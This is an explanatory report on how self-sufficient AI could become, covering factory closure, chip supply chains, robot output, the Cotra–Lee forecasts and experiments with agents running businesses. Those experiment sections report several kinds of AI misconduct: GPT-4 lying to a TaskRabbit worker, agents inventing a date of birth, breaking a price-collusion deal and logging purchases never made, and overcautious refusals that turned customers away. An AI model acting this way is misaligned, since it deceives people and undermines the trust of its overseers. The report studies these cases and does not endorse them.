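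Self-sufficiency would be harder for an AI than these comparisons suggest, because a self-sufficient country still has its own workers, power stations and steel mills. An AI would have to replace the workers too, which means building robots and everything the robots need. It could skip the chips that go into televisions and games consoles, which would make the task somewhat easier. But it couldn't make only AI chips, because robots and power stations also need sensors, motor controllers and other ordinary electronics.

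Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) recommends that the EU give up on self-sufficiency and try to become indispensable, so that other countries would lose too much by cutting it off. An AI could do the same by selling its suppliers something they can't get elsewhere. It could also keep large stocks and qualify a second supplier for each important input. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a supplier's power depends on how long its customers would need to switch or build new capacity, as well as on its market share. An AI that could switch suppliers in a month would be much less vulnerable to a cutoff than one that needed three years, even if both bought all their inputs.

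### How much of itself a factory can make

Engineers have studied production without people most closely for uninhabited places. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes a NASA design for a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from the soil. The first factory, or seed, would weigh 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Robots would pave the site, put up a canopy of solar cells and start digging. A chemical plant would separate the soil into useful elements, a workshop would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts.

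The designers allowed a year for unpacking. After that, the factory would produce its own weight in new equipment every year. If every new factory did the same, there would be 512 factories by the tenth working year.

A plant that can copy itself can finish a large project much sooner. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a 100-ton lunar plant that has to make a million tons of solar cells. Without copying itself, it would need 6,000 years. If it first doubled every year for ten years, the 1,024 plants could finish the job in about six more years.

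Whether a factory can copy itself depends on its closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. The NASA study also covers energy (whether the factory can power its own construction) and information (whether it can control the work without outside help). Controlling the work is easier than making the parts. In 1980, the designers estimated that a description of the whole factory would fill 272 billion bits of memory, which they considered within reach of existing or foreseeable computers. That is 34 gigabytes, which a phone can now hold. If the factory couldn't control itself completely, people on Earth could supervise it, and a capable AI could take over that job.

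Designers check whether a factory can make all its own parts by looking for any it can't make, such as ball bearings, and adding machines that can make them. Those machines may contain other parts that the factory can't make, which require more machines. If each new kind of part requires an average of one or more further kinds, the list of parts never ends. If the average is 0.5, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part needs 2,000 in total, and at 0.9 it needs 10,000.

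The list must end somewhere, because the world's industry already makes all of its own machines. The study could not determine how small a self-sufficient industry could be. Preliminary work on manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was achievable for particular products. The designers called the remaining imports "vitamin parts", because a factory needs them in small amounts but can't make them. Examples include ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. Microelectronics are the hardest of these to make locally, and they are also what a self-improving AI would want most.

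Even incomplete closure can make imports go a very long way. If a system makes a share *c* of its inputs, it has to import the remaining 1 − *c*. Its total inputs are therefore

total = imports / (1 − *c*)

or 1/(1 − *c*) times what it imports.

| Closure | Imports needed for a 100-ton factory | Tons of factory per ton imported |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 tons | 5 |
| 90% | 10 tons | 10 |
| 95% | 5 tons | 20 |
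| 99% | 1 ton | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 1,000 |

Going from 95% to 99% sounds like a small improvement, but it lets the same imports support five times as much growth.

The table measures inputs by weight, which matters most when a rocket has to deliver them. An AI on Earth would care more about cost. Suppose a 100-ton factory contains one ton of imported chips and instruments worth $1 million, and the other 99 tons are worth $10,000 each. The factory has 99% closure by weight, but imports account for about half of its value.

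### Why the last part matters

If a factory with 99% closure loses its imports, it eventually loses all of its production, not just 1%. For example, if it imports motor controllers, it can't build more robots once its stock of them runs out, however much steel it has.

Chip-making already has inputs like this. Factories use a gas called C4F6 to etch some memory and logic chips, and a factory calibrated for the gas can't switch to another. Worldwide sales of the gas were only about $250 million in 2019. Varas and colleagues calculate that if any one of the three biggest producers stopped supplying it, the market would lose $60 million to $100 million of gas, and makers of one type of memory chip would lose $10 billion to $18 billion in sales. If the loss were permanent, chip production could be limited for two or three years while other gas producers built new capacity.

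In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korea. South Korea imported about $400 million of them a year, and $80 billion of its annual chip exports depended on them. Each dollar of chemicals therefore supported $200 of exports, which gave Japan leverage far out of proportion to the value of what it sold. The formula above gives the same ratio at 99.5% closure.

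Stockpiles offer some protection, but they last much longer for a system that only maintains itself than for one that grows. A 100-ton factory with 99% closure that doubles every year needs one ton of imports to build the first copy, two tons in the second year and four in the third. Ten years of growth requires a stockpile of 1,023 tons, more than ten times the weight of the original factory. An AI that lost its suppliers might therefore keep running for years but have to stop growing quite soon.

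Making the last few parts as well can require disproportionately more raw material. The NASA study calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. For more than 90% closure, between 2 and 14 kilograms were enough. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements found in American industry, because some of these are extremely rare in lunar soil. The study concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10%.

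Rare elements are less of a problem on Earth, where geology has concentrated many of them in ores. But a system is still much easier to close if its designers choose simple machines and common materials, and advanced chip factories use some of the most complex machines and specialized materials in industry. An AI that wanted independence might do better to redesign its hardware around what it could easily make, even if the resulting chips were slower.

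A later plan would reach closure gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate it remotely at first, and each generation of machines would make more of the next, until the industry needed no imports and could run itself. By then it would weigh at least 156 tons and include 60 humanoid robots, or up to 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots if it grew faster. The smaller version would weigh 13 times what it imported, so its average closure would be about 92%.

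An AI could approach independence on Earth in the same way. It would remain a customer throughout, buying a smaller share of its inputs each year, though its total purchases might grow if it expanded fast enough.

### Automatic factories can still be far apart

Hanson told Yudkowsky that factories could run without workers and still specialise. His essay *Whither Manufacturing?*, part of their 2008 debate, explains why advanced manufacturing need not be local. In the 1970s, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because large machines did calculations more cheaply. Users bought personal computers anyway, to avoid the trouble of managing shared ones. Hanson thought that futurists had overgeneralised from this example and expected everything, including factories, to become personal and local.

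The best size for a factory depends on several costs. In a plant that processes bulk materials, output rises roughly with volume, while equipment cost rises with surface area. Doubling the plant's length, width and height therefore gives about eight times the output for four times the equipment cost, which halves the equipment cost per unit. But a few big plants have to ship their products further than many small ones, which can also offer more variety and deliver faster.

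Hanson adds that politics can favor either small local plants or large ones. Governments sometimes want local production so that they don't depend on foreigners. Small plants can avoid regulation more easily, while large ones get more subsidies. Where patents give little protection, producers may prefer to sell parts rather than the instructions for making them.

Robots would change many of these costs, but large plants would still have an advantage. An AI that had replaced every worker in the chip industry might therefore no longer need human labour but still need ships, ports and permission to cross borders. Production on that scale would also be hard to hide, although Yudkowsky disputed how much production an AI would need.

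Hanson also doubted that full automation was close. He wrote that producers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do, and that manufacturers that would like to automate everything still employ expensive, intelligent workers because they don't know how to replace them. He was discussing a world without human-level AI, so his argument is weaker for capable AI, but such an AI would still have to discover what those workers know.

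### How many robots there are

Much of the work in the supply chain takes place in spaces built for human bodies, so the output of humanoid robots is a rough measure of how soon machines could take over that work. Manufacturers shipped just over 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (cited in Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000 (cited in Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026).

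Other counts differ considerably. TechNode (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half of the year, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that claims more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. All the counts show very fast growth, and nearly all the robots come from China.

Most of these robots are not doing industrial work. Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60% went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots that companies rent out to perform at events.

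AgiBot, the largest manufacturer of humanoid robots, had built 20,000 of them by September 2026. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company says that building a working prototype, designing a robot for mass production, and setting up supply and maintenance are entirely separate challenges. AgiBot was advertising its success at all three, but a small maker with an impressive video may have only a working prototype.

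Counterpoint Research expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, and one more quarter like the last would be enough to pass that total. TechNode reports a forecast of 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, an increase that requires growth of about 70% a year. Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s.

The next table shows when the total number built would reach three levels, starting from 50,000 in 2026 and ignoring robots that wear out.

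| Annual growth in output | 10 million built | 100 million built | 1 billion built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2035 | 2039 | 2043 |
| Doubling | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Tripling | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |

Few industries double their output every year for fifteen years, so the right-hand column is unlikely. But even the slowest row reaches 100 million robots in just over a decade, so low output today is weak evidence against self-sufficiency within twenty years. Whether the robots will be able to do the work matters more.

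### Ten years or fifty

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it would keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to reproduce their physical equipment as well as their software, so an AI that knew how to run a power station would not qualify if people still ran all the power stations. They would also have to survive events such as geomagnetic storms and find new materials when old sources ran out.

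Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

They differ partly in how quickly they expect companies to adopt the technology available to them. Planned Obsolescence argues that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology could do the work. Lee's experience points to longer delays. Six years before the debate, he wrote about a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. The robots worked, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects that repairs, maintenance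 and thin profit margins held it back.

Waymo's driverless taxis followed a similar path. The software handled 99% of situations ten years ago, Lee says, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Even now that it works, the company needs years to build vehicles and get permission to run them.

Lunch delivery is an imperfect comparison for AI chip supply because delivery robots save only a few dollars a trip, whereas AI companies urgently want more chips and have huge sums to spend. Cotra expects this demand to create strong pressure to automate chip factories. Lee replies that saving workers' wages wouldn't make an existing factory produce much more, so automation would be hugely profitable only if a shortage of workers is preventing companies from building new factories. SEMI's figures suggest that the shortage is at least one of the obstacles.

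### Hands and repairs

Lee considers the human hand far better than anything robots have. It has many touch sensors, moves precisely in many directions, and can pick up fragile objects without crushing them. Robots can dance, which is hard for most people, but they struggle with work that people find easy.

Cotra agrees that current humanoids aren't very useful, but she suspects their software is a bigger problem than their hardware. Cars could steer and brake well enough before software could drive them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that machines may not need to copy human senses, since driverless cars use laser scanners to compensate for their poorer vision. A robot might similarly combine simple pressure sensors with infrared.

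To test whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its AI, one could have a skilled person operate it remotely. If the operator can do the job through the robot's hands, better AI should eventually do it too. If the operator fails, the hardware is inadequate, and a more intelligent AI would have to design better hands before it could do the work.

Lee concedes that poor robot hands might be enough if the robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. He is more worried about repairs. A prototype robot might cost $1 million, run for an hour or two on its battery and break after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts.

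Frequent breakdowns would raise costs for a company that can hire human mechanics, but they could make production impossible for an AI without people, because robots would have to do the repairs. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks, and another robot needs 10 hours to fix it. The robots then spend a tenth of their working time on repairs. If they break after 20 hours, repairs take half their time, and if they break after 10 hours, repairs take all of it. As with the parts list of the lunar factory, the system cannot be self-sufficient once each unit of work creates another full unit of work.

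Lee also expects companies to prefer simpler machines to humanoids. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable, and it can do most of a job if somebody brings it parts. Companies may therefore automate 95% to 99% of the work and pay people to do the rest. Cotra thinks this pattern won't last. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but a single kind of model later learned to write code, answer questions and hold conversations. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical jobs similarly.

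The rapid growth in humanoid robot shipments fits Cotra's view better than Lee's, since Lee named it as something that would change his mind. But he also cared about cost and ease of repair, and shipment figures are weak evidence about either.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared, leaving all the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning they have never put it into words.

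Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that an AI with strong general abilities could do a job badly at first and improve through reading, experiments and trial and error.

The first reply is stronger for chip factories than for their more obscure suppliers. A valve maker with forty customers has less reason to record everything its workers do, but the chip factory still needs the valves. The second reply depends on how quickly an AI can experiment. SEMI reports that only 14% of new chips work the first time, even with experienced engineers, and making a batch of chips takes months. An AI could think much faster between attempts and learn more from each one, but it couldn't run the attempts much faster without changing the factory.

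An AI with suppliers can more easily keep paying the people who already have the expertise. Even after a capable AI could reinvent everything, the delay would cost it more than their wages, which might be its best reason to keep buying expertise.

### An AI that directs unskilled people

AI may be able to replace human expertise before it can replace human physical labor. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, in which an AI has all the expertise but still needs people to do physical work. These workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell each of them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible at least a decade before robots can replace human workers, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

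An AI at this stage would still buy labour but depend much less on any particular person. Today, a chip factory that loses its best engineers is in serious trouble. If an AI needed people only for manual work, it could find a replacement in an afternoon when someone quit. Individual workers would therefore have little bargaining power, though a large strike could still stop production.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra asks whether a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks the number is far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are all over the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

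Suppose 20 million people now do the necessary work. If machines take over 99.9% of it, the remaining work would occupy 20,000 people. But if the supply chain has 50,000 sites and each needs someone present day and night, covering all the shifts would take about five people per site, or 250,000 in total. Most of them would spend nearly all their time waiting. An AI could reduce the number by closing small sites, flying people to where they were needed, or letting some repairs wait.

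Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track each year how many people it needs. She considers the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand very important, because an AI could far more easily find or coerce a thousand.

### Replacing the factories instead of the workers

Cotra's forecast includes a biological route as well as humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in biological laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Planned Obsolescence describes AIs that might eventually run on something like bacteria, which could double in number within hours and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

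Bacteria are an excellent design by the standards of the NASA study, because they need few elements and each one contains all the equipment required to make another. Machines like these would avoid most of the chip supply chain, much as Yudkowsky's nanofactory would.

But nobody knows how to make bacteria that can do the work of a data centre. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds and carry more, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. He accepts that enough very intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. The disagreement is partly about how far intelligence can substitute for experiments, and the record of humanoid robots is almost no evidence on that question.

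### How far to trust the forecasts

Both forecasts are personal judgements about something that has never happened. Lee bases his largely on how slowly earlier robots spread, and Cotra bases hers on the expectation that AI will become much more capable while companies automate the physical work. If AI improves as much as Cotra expects, the slow spread of earlier delivery robots may be a poor guide to how fast later robots will spread.

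Even waiting ten years wouldn't settle the dispute. Suppose Cotra gives a 55% chance of self-sufficient AI within a decade, Lee's view implies 3%, and someone considers the two views equally plausible. If self-sufficient AI hasn't arrived after ten years, that person should still think there is about a 32% chance that Cotra's forecast was the better one, because she gave this outcome a 45% chance. If it has arrived, the chance should be about 95%.

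More useful evidence could come sooner. Cotra and Lee both want to track the number of humanoid robots and how well they work. Cotra would also track the quality of robot hands and the share of chip factory work done by machines. She says that if general-purpose robotics makes no progress over the next few years, she would expect a later date, at least for the robot route.

Neither forecast predicts that an AI would stop trading with humans. Cotra's test concerns what would happen if people were gone, and an AI that passed it could still gain a great deal from having them around.

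### From barely coping to better off alone

Cotra's later milestones help separate these two situations. Planned Obsolescence defines three stages by how a sector's output would change if people or AI were removed. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could first produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if people left.

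The figures below are invented to show the difference, for an industry that produces 100 units with people and AI together.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 30 | 29 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 1 |

By this definition, no major sector of the economy has yet reached adequacy. Tractors have made farmers vastly more productive, but if every farmer stopped work, the tractors would sit idle. Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy, though she expected that a laboratory staffed only by AI agents would get stuck within weeks.

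She applies the same stages to AI production, which includes chips, factories, their equipment and power stations. An AI that had just reached adequacy there would be barely self-sufficient. In the example, it could survive without people but would lose 95% of its output, so it would have a very strong economic reason to keep buying from them. At parity it would still lose 70%.

That reason disappears for labour only at supremacy, when people would add less to production than the resources needed to instruct them, work around them and feed them. This has already happened in chess, where a human partner can no longer help a computer and can at best stay out of its way. People might still own land or mines that an AI could use.

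Cotra expects AI research to reach supremacy first, within a few years of adequacy. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data, and production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee's examples suggest that this installation and building would be slow. The longer it takes, the longer an AI could survive alone but still be much better off with human suppliers.

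## Experiments and recorded cases of AI agents earning, buying and hiring

An AI that buys from people needs an income. Companies already earn a great deal of money by selling the services of AI models, but people at those companies sign the contracts and arrange the supply of chips. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much of this work AI agents can do themselves. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a debit card. To support itself, it has to find a buyer for its work and spend less on supplies and compute than the buyer pays.

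### Work that clients would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested only the first of these abilities. It used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took a person 29 hours and cost $633 on average, although half cost $200 or less. For each project, the agent received a written brief and the files it needed. Human evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

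In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the score of the next model in the company's table.

The freelancers' work was worth $143,991 in total. If an agent with Fable's score succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn about $59,000. If all 99 of its successes were on jobs worth about $200, it would earn about $20,000. Both figures assume that it could charge as much as a person, which would be difficult once thousands of copies of it were offering the same service.

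An agent that took on all 240 jobs would also let down about 140 clients. Some would refuse to pay, and their complaints would make the next job harder to get. The agent would therefore need to know in advance which jobs it could do well, and the index doesn't measure that.

The index also leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. No agent had to find a client or collect a payment. A high score is therefore good evidence that an AI could do a lot of paid work if someone else ran the business.

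### A fridge in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early attempt to let an agent run the business too. In 2025, the company and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payments. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging program. It could also pay Andon Labs by the hour for physical work such as restocking.

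Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up almost all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced it would stop offering discount codes, but brought them back within days.

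The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had a browser for comparing suppliers. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

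The company also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash was a poor manager partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

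A third agent, which designed and sold custom T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful because it had a clearly separate job. The experiment is tiny, but it suggests that an AI could more easily divide work among its copies than use them to catch its own mistakes. It might still want an outside supplier or adviser to help catch those mistakes.

Project Vend included a small make-or-buy decision. Customers wanted logos on their tungsten cubes, and some of the cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser and engraved them in-house. Claudius did not buy the laser itself. It had no way to make payments, so it had to check with a human before every purchase.

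The customers were also unusual, in that many of Anthropic's employees enjoyed tricking the agent. The shop's results improved partly because they got tired of doing so. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a machine of their own, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI that made its money from strangers would have to deal with such customers every day.

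Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. By the end of 2025, the best models could run one at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said at a *Fortune* conference in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, because his company now offers others a platform for agent-run businesses.

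### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, where a year of trading takes much less time and nobody loses money if the agent goes bankrupt. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for the simulated year, paying $2 a day for its location. Sales depend on the price, the weather and the season. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even reliable ones may deliver late or go out of business.

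By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

Earlier models had trouble acting sensibly for that long. According to technews, when Andon Labs began this work in late 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to beat the human baseline.

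The best models get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding another supplier. These skills reduce transaction costs, so they would make it cheaper for a self-improving AI to buy its inputs. But the suppliers in the vending-machine simulation sell generic goods that are easy to replace. The simulation doesn't test whether an agent could persuade a manufacturer to spend $100 million on a machine that only the agent needs.

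A self-supporting agent would also have to pay for its compute. Models produce 60 to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, in a simulated year. At an illustrative price of $25 per million, that output would cost $1,500 to $2,500, and reading all the emails and records would add to the bill. GPT-6 Astra's balance is several times the output cost, but a model that finished the year with $2,000 might have earned less than it cost to run.

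### Finding customers

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* requires agents to invent a business and find customers for it, whereas an agent running a vending machine already has a product to sell and people walking past. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design and results in more detail. Three leading models each started five real businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

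After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers, including an actor who played Santa and was available in time. Claude Fable 5.2 sold much more, mainly same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent heavily on advertising.

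Fable can match a freelancer on 41% of projects, so its main obstacle was probably finding buyers. Its five businesses spent about $1,700 and took in $698, a loss of about $1,013. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, so the businesses would still have lost a little money even if the extra orders cost nothing to fill.

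Three days is a harsh test, since few human businesses make a profit that soon, but the losses would be larger if they included the cost of compute.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives the cost of compute in a similar experiment. The startup gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Together they spent $360 and used about $2,800 of additional compute, an average of $400 per agent, which was more than each agent's budget. An agent that had to pay for its own compute would have needed to earn about $133 a day after other expenses to cover that cost.

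Most of the agents chose to sleep much of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping at least kept costs low for a business with no customers.

### A café and a shop

Andon Labs has also given agents larger businesses to run, with premises and staff. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. An agent can therefore already buy electricity in the ordinary way, at least when a company backs it.

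Within about a month, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Some of this went on one-time opening costs, but Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. An Andon Labs staff member thought Mona forgot earlier orders when they dropped out of the limited text it could consider at once.

The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's compute cost at least as much as the café took in. Even if the coffee and the baristas had been free, the café would have had nothing left on those days after paying for compute. By contrast, the AI in the earlier compute-rental example earned $4 on every chip it rented for $2, and used the difference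 for research.

Cheaper compute would help only a little, because the café also has to pay rent and wages and has hardly any customers. Replacing the manager with an AI saves only one salary. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has the same high costs and was also losing money in September.

According to Lichtenberg, Petersson told an audience member at the *Fortune* conference that agents do best in simple operations. His company had unintentionally demonstrated this when about 25 of the magazine's journalists sent dozens of requests to an agent buying supplies for the event. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Supplying a chip factory that needs 300 inputs would be much harder.

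### Hiring people

The best-known early case of an AI hiring a person dates from 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources. With a researcher's help, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

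By 2026, agents were hiring people for ordinary jobs. At the Stockholm café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. An agent called Luna hired two full-time workers at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop.

Agents can be careless when hiring. When a customer told Claudius that people were stealing from its fridge, it tried to hire that customer as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors.

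People also remain responsible for the workers' employment. The workers at Andon Market have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Newspapers reported this in August 2026 as Luna firing the worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had also forgotten its own lateness policy until someone reminded it.

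An agent with poor memory has to use more compute to supervise human workers, or rely on other people to supervise them. Better memory would therefore make human workers more valuable to the agent, as long as it still couldn't do their jobs itself.

Workers, like suppliers, would probably want payment in advance from an agent they couldn't sue, so the agent could more easily hire people for short errands than for a year of work.

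AI agents can now book people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel, through websites like RentAHuman, which opened in early 2026. The number of people registered on such a site is a poor measure of demand, because registering takes almost no effort. Completed, paid jobs would be much better evidence that agents are buying human labour. Agents can also pay for online services without a bank account. Coinbase's x402 system, launched in 2025, lets a program use digital currency to pay another computer for data or processing.

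The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench had bank accounts but still ran into legal obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and filed 21 requests for human help. Claude Fable 5.2 would not enter a false date of birth on a form, whereas Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. An agent without a legal identity may therefore have to choose between lying and asking a person for help, even to open an account.

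### Agents on both sides of a deal

A self-improving AI might buy from other AIs, or from people who let AIs negotiate for them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, studies this kind of trade in a simulated market where some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The agents search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The study measured how much customers gained and how easily sellers could manipulate them. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained more from replying quickly than from making a good offer.

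Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards, people brought in the snowboards, books and other things their agents had sold.

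Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

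People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku got for them.

Comparative advantage usually leaves a range of prices that both sides would accept, like the wage between $0.02 and $0.20 in the earlier example. Project Deal suggests that the better negotiator gets a better price within that range. A very capable AI would then have an extra reason to buy from people, because it could keep most of the gains, and its suppliers might be content with a poor deal. This would matter less in markets with many buyers, since a supplier with three other offers doesn't need to bargain well.

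AIs do not always cooperate with one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a version of Vending-Bench in which three different models ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email each other. They soon began coordinating their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. Andon Labs scores each agent separately, which gave Sol a reason to cheat. Copies with a shared goal might not have that reason, so the result is better evidence about rival AIs than about one AI working with its copies.

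### What the agents were free to choose

These agents traded because their tasks required it, not because they had compared trade with the alternatives. Claudius had instructions to make a profit by stocking products bought from wholesalers. Others could choose what to sell, but their task was still to earn money from customers. Their willingness to buy from people is therefore almost no evidence that a self-improving AI would prefer trading with humans to building its own production pipeline.

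The agents also used their operators' money. If Mona's café closes, Andon Labs bears the loss and can give the same model another business the next day. An agent whose own survival depended on its income might be more careful or more willing to cheat, but these experiments can't show which.

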